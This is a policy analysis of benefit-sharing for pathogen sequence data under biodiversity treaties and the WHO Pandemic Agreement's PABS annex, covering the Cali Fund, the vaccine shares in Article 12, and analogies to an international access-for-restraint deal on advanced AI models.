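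The West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 infected at least 28,000 people. In *“Just” Sharing*, Bagley (2022) traces how one virus from that outbreak led to a medicine. The Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine, a German research centre, sequenced the virus from a survivor in Guinea and uploaded the sequence to the public database GenBank without restrictions.

The institute also held physical samples. Anyone who wanted one had to sign a contract acknowledging that they would need to negotiate benefit-sharing with Guinea for any commercial product. Using the sequence required no such contract. The American company Regeneron took the sequence from GenBank and used it to help develop an antibody treatment, now sold as Inmazeb. Nothing indicates that it used the institute's samples.

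The US government committed more than $400 million to researching and developing the drug, and American regulators approved it in October 2020. The government agreed to buy all Regeneron could produce, and supplied the drug free to the Democratic Republic of the Congo during later outbreaks. Guinea had no claim to money, doses or a lower price.

Better tracing would not have helped Guinea, because the US belongs to neither biodiversity treaty and Guinea had not yet passed a benefit-sharing law. Even if both countries had had suitable laws, Guinea would still have needed to find out that Regeneron had downloaded the file, which GenBank allows without registration. Bagley relies on research by Edward Hammond, who cited a scientific paper about the drug's development. A company that published no such paper would be much harder to detect.

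Guinea would then have to show that the company got the sequence from this file and used it in the product. Companies can get the same data from another database or a colleague, and viruses from neighbouring countries may have almost identical sequences. A vaccine designer may also change parts of the sequence so that human cells make more of the viral protein, and the product then won't exactly match any uploaded file.

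It is also unclear how much credit a country deserves for one sequence. Bagley notes that the Guinean sequence was valuable partly because researchers could compare it with others in the database to identify which part of the virus to attack. If Guinea deserves a share of the profits, the countries that supplied the other sequences may have a claim too.

Some researchers use sequences because samples come with conditions. In 2017 a Canadian team built the horsepox virus from GenBank data. It could have asked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for a sample, but it would have had to accept terms affecting any future products. Bagley says the team apparently chose synthesis to avoid those terms. Stricter contracts for samples may therefore lead more users to choose the data instead, at least while the data stay free.

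### The Cali Fund

Under the biodiversity treaties, governments have tried to raise money from sequence data without tracing each use. They began discussing the problem at their 2016 summit, and in 2022 they agreed in Montreal on the principle that users should share the benefits fairly. Two years later, in Cali, Colombia, they agreed to create a fund for contributions from large companies in industries that rely on sequence data. They launched the Cali Fund in Rome in February 2025, as reported in Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*.

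The recommended contribution is 1 per cent of a company's profits or 0.1 per cent of its revenue. A company with $2 billion in revenue and $300 million in profit would pay $3 million by the first method or $2 million by the second. It would not have to list the sequences it used. According to Strobeyko, the request covers companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

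Governments hoped the fund would raise about $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025 it had received one deposit of $1,000 and earned $7 in interest, according to the *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) of the MPTF Office, the UN office that administers the fund. Mediafax's *Un fond mondial trebuia să strângă un miliard de dolari* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation, puts receipts at $7,085 when the next biodiversity summit opened in Armenia in October 2026, with $10,656 pledged. By 10 November the total received had reached $10,588, all from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). The November figure doesn't come from the fund's own accounts, but it is close to what companies had already pledged.

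Large companies could afford more. The research group Zero Carbon Analytics, cited by Mediafax, estimates that the 15 biggest drug companies could have contributed about $756 million under the guidelines, out of combined 2025 profits of about $161 billion. Makowska-Curran, an analyst at the London School of Economics, estimates that the fund could raise between $929 million and $3.6 billion a year from nearly 22,000 companies, according to El Espectador's *COP17*.

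But the payments are voluntary, and companies get the same data whether or not they pay. Strobeyko adds that the decision creating the fund isn't legally binding and that nobody is responsible for enforcing it. The industry also objects to the formula. Guilherme Cintra of IFPMA told the Guardian that companies don't develop every medicine with sequence data, so a contribution based on total revenue could be disproportionate. He also warned of overlap with existing access laws. A company could have to pay both the fund and a country with its own rules on sequences, and Strobeyko finds no clear way yet to prevent this.

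The lack of tracing is probably not the main reason the Cali Fund failed. Flu companies pay their annual PIP contributions without product tracing, but they need virus strains from WHO's network. The Cali Fund has nothing comparable to withhold, so its receipts are much better evidence against voluntary payment than against a general levy.

The fund still faces part of the tracing problem. Companies want certificates confirming that a contribution covers their use of genetic data, but Asianet Newsable reports that this is difficult because companies can obtain sequences by so many routes. The problem also affects how the money is distributed. Users download data 34 million times a year from the three linked public databases, GenBank and its European and Japanese partners, but only 16 per cent of the sequences there include a country of origin. If governments shared out the money according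 to these records, countries with poorly labelled data could lose out.

At the Armenian summit, governments confirmed the recommended rates but put off other decisions until their 2028 meeting in Quito, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*. They still have to decide which companies should pay, how to calculate contributions and divide the money, and what to require of databases. Egypt proposed a new database, which the EU opposed as too expensive. The EU also opposed mandatory payments, according to News.at's *UNO-Artenschutzkonferenz*. GSK has said it will decide whether to contribute once there is more clarity, so the delay gives companies in its position another reason to wait.

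### Two designs for pathogen data

Negotiators on the Pandemic Agreement face the same problem, but with a narrower set of data that is needed more urgently. In July 2026 they considered two designs for the PABS system. The Africa Group set out one in *The Federated Model* (2026), and the European Union presented the other in *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026).

Under the Africa Group's design, a sequence would stay on computers chosen by the country that provided it, whether its own, a regional centre's or those of a recognised international host. WHO would keep a searchable index but no sequences. A researcher would register once, accept a data agreement and send an analysis to run on the computers holding the data. Only the results would come back. Manufacturers would also have to sign a contract with WHO.

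Each sequence would carry a *unique persistent identifier*, a permanent code linking it to the original sample, and the host would log every query against that code. Users who broke the rules could receive a warning or lose their access. The proposal rules out downloads of raw sequences even in an emergency. However, *WHO* (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for Third World Network, says the provider could permit downloads. That would be considerably looser, and the Africa Group will have to decide whether to allow downloads before anyone can write the rules.

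The EU would build on existing laboratories and databases. A providing country could choose among three kinds of access, marked like traffic lights:

- Green access carries no benefit-sharing conditions.
- Orange access requires the user to promise to sign a contract with WHO later.
- Red access requires a signed contract first.

Even users with green access would accept some binding terms, such as those on biosafety and identifiers. Only some databases would require registration. Countries could also share the same pathogen outside the system.

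| | Federated Model | Hybrid Model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequences sit | With a host chosen by the provider; WHO holds an index | In databases that WHO recognises, and possibly elsewhere too |
| Registration | Required of everyone | Depends on the database; a provider may insist on it |
| Download of raw sequences | Ruled out in the Africa Group's text | Possible, including from open databases |
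| When benefit-sharing duties arise | Before access | Before access, after a promise to sign, or not as a condition of access |

Despite the differences in this table, both sides want a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, contracts with manufacturers, and identifiers that stay with a sequence, according to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing for Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The EU has changed its position on identifiers. Its October 2025 proposal did not require traceability for sequence data, according to the South Centre's *SC comments on EU Proposal on PABS of 17 October 2025* (2025). But Buder explains that an identifier doesn't create a legal obligation by itself. It can show where a file came from, but if the user is anonymous, WHO won't know whom to ask for payment.

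Critics see the green option as the EU design's main flaw. Companies would prefer sequences without benefit-sharing conditions and might ignore data from a country that insisted on a contract. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan also criticise the orange option, because the proposal sets no deadline for signing the promised contract and no penalty for failing to sign. The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) argues that the Pandemic Agreement doesn't allow such a system. The agreement puts pathogen sharing and benefit-sharing on an equal footing, so the annex can't oblige states to share while letting users decide whether to take on duties.

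Supporters reply that scientists already use several kinds of database and won't all move to a new one. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention makes this argument in an interview quoted by Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*. She thinks a hybrid could bring in more benefits, but only with enforceable obligations and identifiers to trace how people use the data. In its slides, the EU asks critics to compare the design with today's fragmented arrangements rather than with an ideal system that companies might refuse to join.

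### Whether registration slows research

The EU and other industrialised countries fear that rigid rules would slow research, burden small companies and push users out of the system, according to Buder. This concern covers several requirements, some of which would cause more delay than others.

Registration alone seems a small burden, since researchers already register to use GISAID, the database that Indonesia used for its flu sequences. In *Open access or open extraction?*, an article promoted by the AIDS Healthcare Foundation, de Lima Campos and Sylvester point out that databases can also identify automated users without preventing computers from exchanging data. They describe a Brazilian public laboratory that uploaded a coronavirus sequence within hours but had no way to learn who downloaded it or what products it contributed to. They want all users, including universities, to register,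 because companies often build on academic work.

In July, negotiators questioned the managers of five databases for several hours. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026), in *WHO*, say that delegates from developing countries heard no technical reason against registration. The managers of GenBank and its partners worried about having to police their users. The managers of most of the databases suggested searching patents, publications and regulatory documents for sequence identifiers instead, with the help of AI, but conceded that this would be difficult. The account comes from critics of the EU's position and relies on unnamed delegates, but the concession is plausible because a company has little reason to mention an identifier that could lead to a bill.

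A ban on downloads would change research much more. Scientists often combine sequences from many places with their own data, and they would have to do this on computers run by someone else. The Ebola drug depended on such comparisons. The Africa Group says queries would take 5 to 30 minutes, and cites a European genomic network covering 22 countries. That speed would be enough for many purposes. It is less clear how well the system would handle a new method that needs unusual software, or how soon every country would have a reliable host.

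The ban may also be less secure than the proposal claims. The permitted results include alignments, which set sequences side by side, usually letter by letter. A user who received a full alignment could copy the sequence out of it. The host could remove the letters, but it would still have to release at least part of the sequence to anyone designing an mRNA vaccine, and would then depend on the contract to control what the user did with it.

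Once a virus crosses a border, a laboratory outside the system could also defeat the ban by sequencing it and uploading the file to GenBank. The Africa Group's rules would prevent this only if every country able to find the virus followed them.

Strobeyko would keep contracts for physical samples but leave access to sequences largely open. Users would take on duties later, when they published research, applied for a patent or sold a product, and would have to disclose where their data came from. Love's proposal to tie supply contracts to sales also works at this stage, but doesn't need that disclosure. Registration would still help countries learn who uses their data and give WHO a chance to sign up companies early. A ban on downloads adds much less, and seems hard to justify if it causes even moderate delays in an outbreak.

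Whichever design negotiators choose, they will also have to decide how far a duty still applies to a sequence after people alter it. *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the African countries, asked at the close of the July talks for more work on products derived from shared sequences. Unless the rules cover such products, a company could change a sequence slightly and claim that it was using something new.

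### Tracing model access and model weights

A closed AI model already works much as the Africa Group wants pathogen data to work, because users send in questions and get back only the answers. The developer can meter that use and cut it off. An open model is more like a file on GenBank, because a website can only count the downloads, and nobody can meter or cut off use of the copies.

A user can also copy a closed model, at least in part, by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them, a technique known as *distillation*. The imitation may be weaker, but the original developer can't switch it off. Developers can limit requests and look for suspicious patterns, though a determined user could spread the requests over many accounts. An access guarantee that gave a state very generous use of a closed model would make distillation easier. Unless the agreement covered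 distillation too, the state could keep its promise not to release its own model and still help circulate an imitation of someone else's.

Tracing is therefore a manageable problem for the benefits in an access-for-restraint deal, but checking the restraint is harder. A release under the state's own name is easy to see, but weights could also appear on an anonymous website after a theft or after an official quietly passed them on. A state could retrain its model slightly, rename it and have a foreign start-up publish it. It could also give the weights privately to an ally, with no public release to notice.

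Investigators would have one advantage over those who trace viruses. Different laboratories can find nearly the same virus in different patients, whereas each set of weights comes from a particular training run. Investigators could often tell whether a published model was a copy by comparing it with the original, but they would need the state's cooperation because the original is closed. A developer could also mark each authorised copy with small differences, so that investigators could trace a leaked file to the office or data centre it came from. However, further training might blur the marks, and even a clear match would identify the copy but not the person who took it.

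Suppose that in a given year there is a 1 per cent chance that a state secretly arranges a release of its model, and a 4 per cent chance that thieves steal the weights and publish them. If the weights appear online and there is no other evidence, the chance that the state was responsible is one in five. An agreement that cut off access only when guilt was more likely than not would leave the state unpunished, so a state could cheat safely by making the release look like a theft. An agreement that cut off access after every leak would prevent this, but four out of five of the states it punished would be victims of theft.

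Punishing every leak may still be defensible if states can do a lot to prevent theft. The Africa Group would similarly hold the host of sequence data accountable for a breach. A state that knew it would lose access after any leak would have good reason to guard its weights well. But its rivals would have a reason to steal and publish the weights, since the state would then lose its access. Few governments would accept a deal that gave their rivals this power.

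A more workable agreement would set security standards and let inspectors check compliance before anything went wrong. States would have to limit the number of copies, record who could reach them and report suspected thefts quickly. After a leak, a state that had met the standards would keep its access while investigators looked for the source. A state that had ignored them would lose some or all of its access, whether or not anyone could prove intent. However, inspectors would have to enter places where states keep some of their most valuable technology.

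## The promised share of vaccines, and what an AI guarantee would promise

The most valuable benefit in the Pandemic Agreement is a share of the vaccines, medicines and tests that companies make during a pandemic. Article 12 sets the size of the share but leaves most other details to the annex. An AI access guarantee would need similar details, and past vaccine promises give some idea of which matter most.

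### What Article 12 promises

Developing countries had pressed for a fixed share of production, according to Morich and colleagues, and they got one with qualifications. Under the text reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), the main duty begins once WHO has declared a *pandemic emergency*, the highest level of alert in international health law. Each participating manufacturer would then have to give WHO rapid access "targeting 20%" of its real-time production of countermeasures against the pathogen, donating at least 10 per cent of production and reserving the rest of the share for WHO at affordable prices.

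Suppose the participating manufacturers together make 500 million vaccine doses a month. WHO would get 100 million of them, at least 50 million free. Vaccinating 70 per cent of Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people, at two doses each, would take 2.1 billion doses. Even if WHO sent its whole share to Africa, supplying that many would take 21 months.

WHO can't fully count on the second 50 million. Only the donation has a firm minimum, and the text allows "flexibility" over the rest, depending on each manufacturer's nature and capacity. This could mean that a company may choose how to make up its 20 per cent. But a company could also argue that 20 per cent is only a target, and that if it has little spare capacity it may donate 10 per cent and reserve another 3. If every manufacturer did that, WHO would get 65 million doses a month instead of 100 million. The annex could prevent this by setting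 a minimum for the whole share.

Outside a pandemic emergency, the promises are much vaguer.

| Situation | What companies would owe under contracts with WHO | What the annex still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic emergency | A target of 20 per cent of production, with at least 10 per cent donated | Which companies owe it, what "affordable" means, and how far the reserved part can shrink |
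| Public health emergency of international concern, a lower level of alert | Access to countermeasures, with no percentage | How much, how soon and at what price |
| Any time | Options such as training, joint research, licences for manufacturers in developing countries, and technology transfer | Which options each company must choose |

WHO declared the lower level of alert for Ebola in 2014 and for Zika in 2016. Countries facing such an outbreak need vaccines while the disease is still regional, partly to stop it from spreading. But the 20 per cent target would apply only if the outbreak became a pandemic, so a country that reported a virus early and helped to contain it might never receive the main benefit.

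The annex must also define "participating manufacturer". The SciDev.Net article *pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest* describes the duty as falling on drug companies in participating countries. Article 12 is less clear, because the duty operates through contracts with WHO, and the text doesn't require every company in those countries to sign one. The definition could greatly affect WHO's supply. If the companies that signed made only half of the world's doses, WHO's 20 per cent would be 10 per cent of world production. The United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, took no part in the agreement.

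Even the list of diseases is unfinished. In September 2026, the draft definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential still had a note about possibly excluding influenza (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). If negotiators exclude it, WHO would have to rely on its existing influenza contracts in a flu pandemic, and many of those promise only half as much.

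### Pledges and deliveries since 2009

No pandemic has tested a promise quite like Article 12's. Poorer countries were promised vaccines in the 2009 influenza pandemic and during COVID-19, but the 2009 promises relied on donations and the COVID-19 promises mainly on joint purchasing.

When WHO declared the H1N1 influenza pandemic in June 2009, rich countries had already reserved much of the expected vaccine through advance contracts. That September, the US and eight other governments offered to share part of their supplies, and the US promised 10 per cent of its supply. Pledges from governments and companies eventually reached about 200 million doses. Deliveries began in January 2010, after the autumn wave had passed in much of the northern hemisphere. By WHO's count, 78 million doses reached 77 countries, about 39 per cent of the amount pledged.

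Production had started slowly, and governments kept the early doses for their own people. The US postponed its donations until it had enough for Americans at high risk. Australia told its manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before exporting to the US, so even a rich buyer with a contract could be made to wait. Recipient countries also had to accept legal terms and prepare vaccination plans before WHO would ship anything. Demand then fell because the pandemic proved milder than many had feared, so some of the missing 122 million doses were no longer wanted. The late start is therefore better evidence of failure than the size of the shortfall.

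In 2020, WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines for countries at every level of income. They aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. COVAX made its first delivery, to Ghana, in February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. It delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, two years after the original deadline, it had delivered almost two billion doses.

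Rich countries were supposed to buy through COVAX too, but many made their own deals with manufacturers. By March 2021, rich countries, with 16 per cent of the world's people, had ordered about 70 per cent of that year's expected vaccine supply. Canada had ordered five times as much as it needed. *Arguments Against the Inequitable Distribution of Vaccines* (Eccleston-Turner and Rourke, 2021) describes how these purchases left fewer doses for COVAX. Rich governments also offered manufacturers attractive prices, as well as legal protection in case a vaccine caused harm.

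Export restrictions made the shortage worse. COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and in March 2021 India held back exports to deal with its own outbreak. The institute's deliveries to COVAX didn't resume until November. By then, rich countries were donating surplus doses, but many were close to expiring. UNICEF reported that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021, mostly for this reason.

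Article 12 improves on both schemes by giving WHO a claim on doses from the first batch, as the influenza contracts do, whereas a donor usually gives away what it has left over. But the rest of the agreement does little to prevent other governments from obstructing supply. Governments need only "consider" setting aside part of their purchases for countries in difficulty, and they "should avoid" unnecessarily large national stockpiles. They recognise the importance of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary, but none of these provisions bans export restrictions. Donors must "endeavour" to give vaccines with enough shelf life.

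Advance purchases could still leave manufacturers owing more doses than they make. Suppose that companies making 500 million doses a month have already sold 450 million to governments. If they also owe WHO 20 per cent of production, or 100 million doses, they are 50 million short. If they had signed with WHO first, they could have told later buyers that those doses were unavailable. Having sold to governments first, they would have to break a contract, and they may be more reluctant to break one with a government that has paid in advance than one with WHO.

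An export ban would cut the supply even if the contracts were sound. If countries that made 60 per cent of the doses stopped all exports, WHO would receive only 40 million of its 100 million doses a month. Article 12 calls for rules that make countermeasures easier to export. Governments could strengthen these rules in the annex by promising not to block WHO's share, though a government facing a deadly outbreak might break that promise too.

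### Should vaccines depend on samples?

Governments have yet to agree on whether sharing pathogens must go together with sharing benefits, according to The Indian Express's *Members call for constructive engagement for pathogen access, benefit sharing* (2026). The legal scholars Eccleston-Turner and Rourke think linking the two is a mistake. They argue that governments took a market arrangement meant to pay for conservation and applied it to two different problems, the need for virus samples and the shortage of vaccines, without solving either.

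Their central argument is about incentives. If WHO gave vaccines to countries according to the samples they supplied, countries would have a reason to share samples, but a country with a severe outbreak and no useful samples would lose out. Distributing vaccines according to need, as both the PIP Framework and Article 12 require, is fairer, but a country can then expect vaccines whether or not it shares. A state that wants a specific reward may prefer a private deal with a company or another government.

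The scholars also think WHO has a weak bargaining position during a pandemic, because a vaccine manufacturer is then one of few sellers and WHO is one of many buyers. If negotiations fail, the company can sell elsewhere, while people in poorer countries may die. A promise of future vaccines can also give governments false confidence and distort their pandemic plans.

They add that treating samples as property can damage trust between countries. In 2012, a doctor in Saudi Arabia sent a patient's sample to the Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands, where scientists found the coronavirus that causes MERS. The centre applied for a patent covering the virus's genetic sequence and set its own terms for supplying the virus to others. The Saudi government objected that this violated its sovereign rights. WHO urged countries to share samples through its collaborating centres, although it had recognised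 those rights in the 2011 PIP Framework.

Eccleston-Turner and Rourke would separate pathogen sharing from vaccine distribution, as Hampton has also argued. Scientists would share pathogens through a common pool, and governments would set up another system to distribute vaccines based on people's right to health, regardless of which pathogens their country had supplied.

A trade of this kind can't produce a fair distribution on its own. Roughly half of the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries. If WHO delivered its entire 20 per cent share of vaccines to them and they had no other supply, they would still get less than half of an equal share. The 20 per cent figure came from a negotiation, not from an estimate of need.

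But sharing vaccines separately from samples has a discouraging record. COVAX appealed to solidarity and offered every country the advantages of buying together, without asking for samples in return, and rich countries undercut it anyway. The 2009 donations didn't depend on samples either. These cases show how badly voluntary sharing can work in a shortage, so they count against separating vaccines from samples at least as much as they count against trading one for the other.

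The AIDS Healthcare Foundation, which campaigns for the trade, makes a similar point in *Legal Experts Warn Proposed Pandemic Deal Undermines Equity*: countries shared COVID-19 samples and sequences within days, but people in many poorer countries then waited months or years for vaccines. Eleven experts who signed a legal brief circulated by the foundation agree with the South Centre that Article 12 ties pathogen sharing to vaccine access. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the talks in September 2026 stressed the need for contracts.

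Uncertainty about where the next virus will appear partly answers the argument about incentives. A government may support a system that distributes by need, even without a reward for each sample, for the same reason that people buy insurance. This is a stronger reason to join than to stick to the system later, when the country has a rare virus and a company offers it a better deal. The trade seems most useful for getting companies to sign before a pandemic. Deciding who should then receive the doses, and how many would be enough, is a separate problem.

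### Paying before the next pandemic

A country could share pathogens for decades without receiving vaccines under Article 12's main promise, because it applies only in a pandemic emergency. Suerie Moon, writing in the briefing by Morich and colleagues, proposes regular payments in the meantime. The money could pay for training, laboratories and technology transfer, and would give countries some benefit as soon as their duty to share began.

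Companies could pay an annual subscription for unlimited access to pathogens and data, or a fee for particular materials. They could also owe royalties if a product later made money. Moon expects royalties to arrive too late and too unpredictably to get the system started. Subscriptions would bring in money sooner, but companies won't want to pay for a sequence they can download free elsewhere, a weakness the Cali Fund shares.

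Moon therefore wants governments to make mandatory contributions, at least at first. If the system cost $100 million a year and countries paid in proportion to national income, high-income countries would pay $64.7 million, upper-middle-income countries $27.5 million, lower-middle-income countries $7.1 million, and low-income countries $0.4 million. She suggests taking the money from defence or general health budgets, as a kind of insurance premium, because foreign aid is already shrinking.

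The fund for an international treaty on crop seeds shows why Moon wants the payments to be mandatory. It raised $36.9 million between 2009 and mid-2025, mostly in voluntary contributions from European governments. Only $0.8 million came from users of the seeds. The High Seas Treaty, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to her plan because developed countries must pay into a special fund each year while members work out how to share money from marine genetic resources.

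Regular payments wouldn't replace the promised vaccines. At $5 a dose, $100 million would buy 20 million doses, a fifth of what WHO would receive in one month in the earlier example. But countries could check every year whether the other side had paid, instead of waiting for a pandemic to find out whether it kept its promises.

The case for providing benefits along the way is even stronger for an AI deal, because restraint is continuous and a developer can provide its service continuously too. A state that has refrained for a month could expect a month's access, and would soon notice if the service was slow or missing.

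### The terms of an AI guarantee

A promise of "access to advanced AI" would be at least as vague as "affordable prices" in Article 12. A state would need to know which model it would get, how soon after release, how much it could use the model, what it would pay, and which features the developer would withhold.

| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The best model that is generally available | The best model that the developer offers to any outside customer, with listed exceptions |
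| Delay | "Timely" access | At most 30 days after the first outside customer gets it |
| Capacity | A target share of computing capacity | A minimum share, at the same speed that paying customers get |
| Price | "Affordable" | A free allowance, then no more than comparable customers pay, with a lower cap for poorer countries |
| Withheld features | Anything the developer considers dangerous | A short list that an independent body reviews regularly |

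Which model a guarantee covers matters because developers don't always release their strongest systems to everyone. In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected users first. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra that September, but the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cybersecurity abilities. A guarantee of the best generally available model would have left out Mythos Preview and included Astra without the features a government might most want for finding weaknesses in its own networks.

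Before Astra's release, Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Such testing helps a government judge a danger, but it doesn't give the country's hospitals or ministries a service they can use.

A developer might reasonably withhold some features even from a friendly state, because a tool that finds weaknesses in a network can also help to attack one. Under an agreement, the developer could instead run its strongest model on software the state depends on, then give the state a list of weaknesses and fixes. The state would get much of the defensive benefit without a tool it could turn on others, much as a country can receive a vaccine without the virus. But the state would have to show the developer its software, and few governments would do that for their military systems.

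Promising a percentage of capacity has the same advantage as in the vaccine contracts, since the amount recipients get grows with the developer's output. But a percentage that sounds generous may provide rather little per person. Suppose a developer can process 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) and reserves 2 per cent for states that refrain. Those states would get 200 billion tokens a day, which among 100 million people is 2,000 tokens each, or around 1,500 words. That would be enough for a few short questions, but not for software that works on long tasks by itself, which can use far more.

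Computing capacity is also harder to save than vaccine, because WHO can store a dose for a few months but computing time that goes unused today is lost. The guarantee should specify whether unused capacity carries over, and whether states get their share at busy times or only when demand is low. It should also specify how long the promise lasts, because a two-year subscription would not be enough for a state that refrains for ten years.

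The permitted delay may be the most important term, but Article 12 sets no time limit for "rapid". A delay of a few months can lead to many deaths in a pandemic, and in AI it can make the guarantee worthless.

### What the guarantee would be worth

A state should compare the guarantee with what it could get without one, which for most states is an open model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If a state received the guaranteed model on the day it was released, it would be about four months ahead of what it could download. A one-month delay would reduce that lead to about three months, and after a six-month delay the guaranteed model would be worse than the free one.

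Suppose a government would pay $10 million a month for the best closed model and $8 million for the best open one. The guarantee is worth $2 million a month to it, even if the developer usually charges $10 million for the service. The developer may think its offer is generous, while the government sees a modest improvement on something it already has.

The fallback gets worse if others refrain too. Assume that closed models keep improving at a steady pace and that the guarantee comes with a one-month delay.

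| What happens to open models | How far the fallback is behind after a year | Lead that the guarantee buys |
|---|---|---|
| Releases continue as before | 4 months | 3 months |
| One holdout keeps releasing models that are 10 months behind | 10 months | 9 months |
| Everyone refrains | 16 months | 15 months |

In the last case, the newest open model is the one that was already available when the agreement began. It was four months behind then and is sixteen months behind a year later. If the government in the earlier example would now pay only $3 million a month for that model, the value of the guarantee has risen from $2 million a month to $7 million. The wider gap also makes the government more dependent on the developer, because it would lose $7 million a month instead of $2 million if the developer withdrew access.

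A lead measured in months is a rough guide to value. A hospital that uses AI to summarise notes may hardly notice a lead of four months, but a team defending a network against newer models might badly need it. The comparison also leaves out the privacy and permanence of an open model that a government runs on its own chips. Some governments would choose an older model with these advantages over a newer one that a foreign company monitors. Others lack the chips or the staff to run their own, and a working service could be worth much more to them than the table suggests.

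A state that can build powerful models could still use its own if everyone stopped releasing weights, so its fallback wouldn't get worse. If its model is three months behind the best, guaranteed access with a one-month delay would put it two months ahead of where it would otherwise be, however many others withhold their weights. A state with no models of its own would gain far more, but it has no weights to release. The guarantee is therefore likely to be worth least to the states whose restraint matters most, and they will probably ask for something else as well.

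## Why the Pandemic Agreement's annex is still unfinished

WHO's members agree that countries should share dangerous pathogens quickly and that WHO should get part of the resulting vaccines. But they have spent years arguing about when a company has to promise those vaccines, what else it should owe, and who would enforce its commitments.

### From the 2021 mandate to the 2027 deadline

In December 2021, soon after scientists in southern Africa reported Omicron, a special session of the World Health Assembly set up a body to negotiate a pandemic agreement. Governments missed their May 2024 deadline and gave themselves up to another year.

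The Assembly adopted the agreement in May 2025, after a committee had approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Negotiators had got it that far by leaving the details of the PABS system to an annex that they would write later. This saved the agreement, but no state can sign until the annex is finished, so a dispute over one article has blocked everything else. In September 2026, the EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained that the "mother agreement" was being "kept hostage" (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

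A new working group began negotiating the annex in July 2025. *Pandemic Agreement on Hold* (Morich, 2026) describes the group's first six months. In August, governments submitted 17 proposals representing the views of about 100 countries. In October, the six officials who steer the group produced a seven-page draft. Delegations spent the next two meetings restoring what they thought it had left out, and the draft grew to 37 pages. They found little common ground except on who would oversee the system.

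The steering officials tried again in March 2026 with a draft that had far fewer square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, objected that this only looked like progress. It said the draft had replaced the most disputed terms, including how much companies should pay, with general language that settled nothing. Many delegations refused to negotiate from the draft and returned to an earlier text.

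Countries extended their sixth meeting by a week, then agreed on 1 May that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). The Assembly moved the deadline to May 2027 and allowed for a special session in 2026 if countries finished early. South Africa's delegate warned that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex", according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026).

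The group met again in July, when it considered the Federated and Hybrid Models, and in September. For the ninth meeting, in November, France's Anne-Claire Amprou joined Brazil's Tovar da Silva Nunes as co-chair. She had co-chaired the last stage of the talks on the main agreement, which ended in consensus. After two weeks, da Silva Nunes reported "significant progress" on both access and benefit-sharing, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), but the group still had no agreed text.

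Three more rounds will follow in January, February and March 2027. They cover 19 weekdays, according to the dates in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), published by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. Even if negotiators finish on time, the agreement will still need sixty ratifications. Helen Clark, the former New Zealand prime minister who co-chaired an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, estimated in May 2026 that the agreement could be two or three years from taking effect.

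### What each side wants

Two overlapping groups have led the demand for binding contracts. The Africa Group speaks for the 47 countries of WHO's African region and, in these talks, also for Egypt, Somalia and Sudan. The Group for Equity has 33 members from several regions. According to the South Centre, the two groups together represent more than 80 countries and about three-quarters of the world's population.

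Some members of the Group for Equity have vaccine industries of their own. Buder lists Brazil, China, India and Indonesia among the members, and manufacturers in those countries could also owe doses under the contracts that the group wants.

In December 2025 the two groups submitted draft contracts modelled on those of the PIP Framework. One would cover transfers between laboratories in a WHO network, another would cover transfers to companies and other outsiders, and a third would cover sequence data, which the influenza contracts leave out. Nobody could receive a sample or a sequence without first accepting the relevant contract. According to the South Centre, companies would owe much more than the 20 per cent of production in Article 12:

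- They would also reserve 20 per cent of production, at not-for-profit prices, during a public health emergency of international concern, the lower level of alert for which Article 12 sets no percentage.
- Commercial users would pay up to 1.5 per cent a year of their gross revenue from each product.
- Manufacturers would license their patents and know-how to WHO without charging royalties, and WHO could pass the licences on to manufacturers in developing countries.
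- Nobody could claim intellectual property over the shared material and data, or over anything developed from them.

A company that broke its contract could lose access to pathogens or face arbitration.

These are large demands. A vaccine with $10 billion in annual sales would owe $150 million a year at the full rate, more than four times what the whole influenza industry paid WHO under the PIP Framework in 2025. The ban on intellectual property would probably worry companies more than the payments, because competitors could copy a product that was expensive to develop. The South Centre describes royalty-free licences, without the ban, as an intermediate position, so some compromise seems possible.

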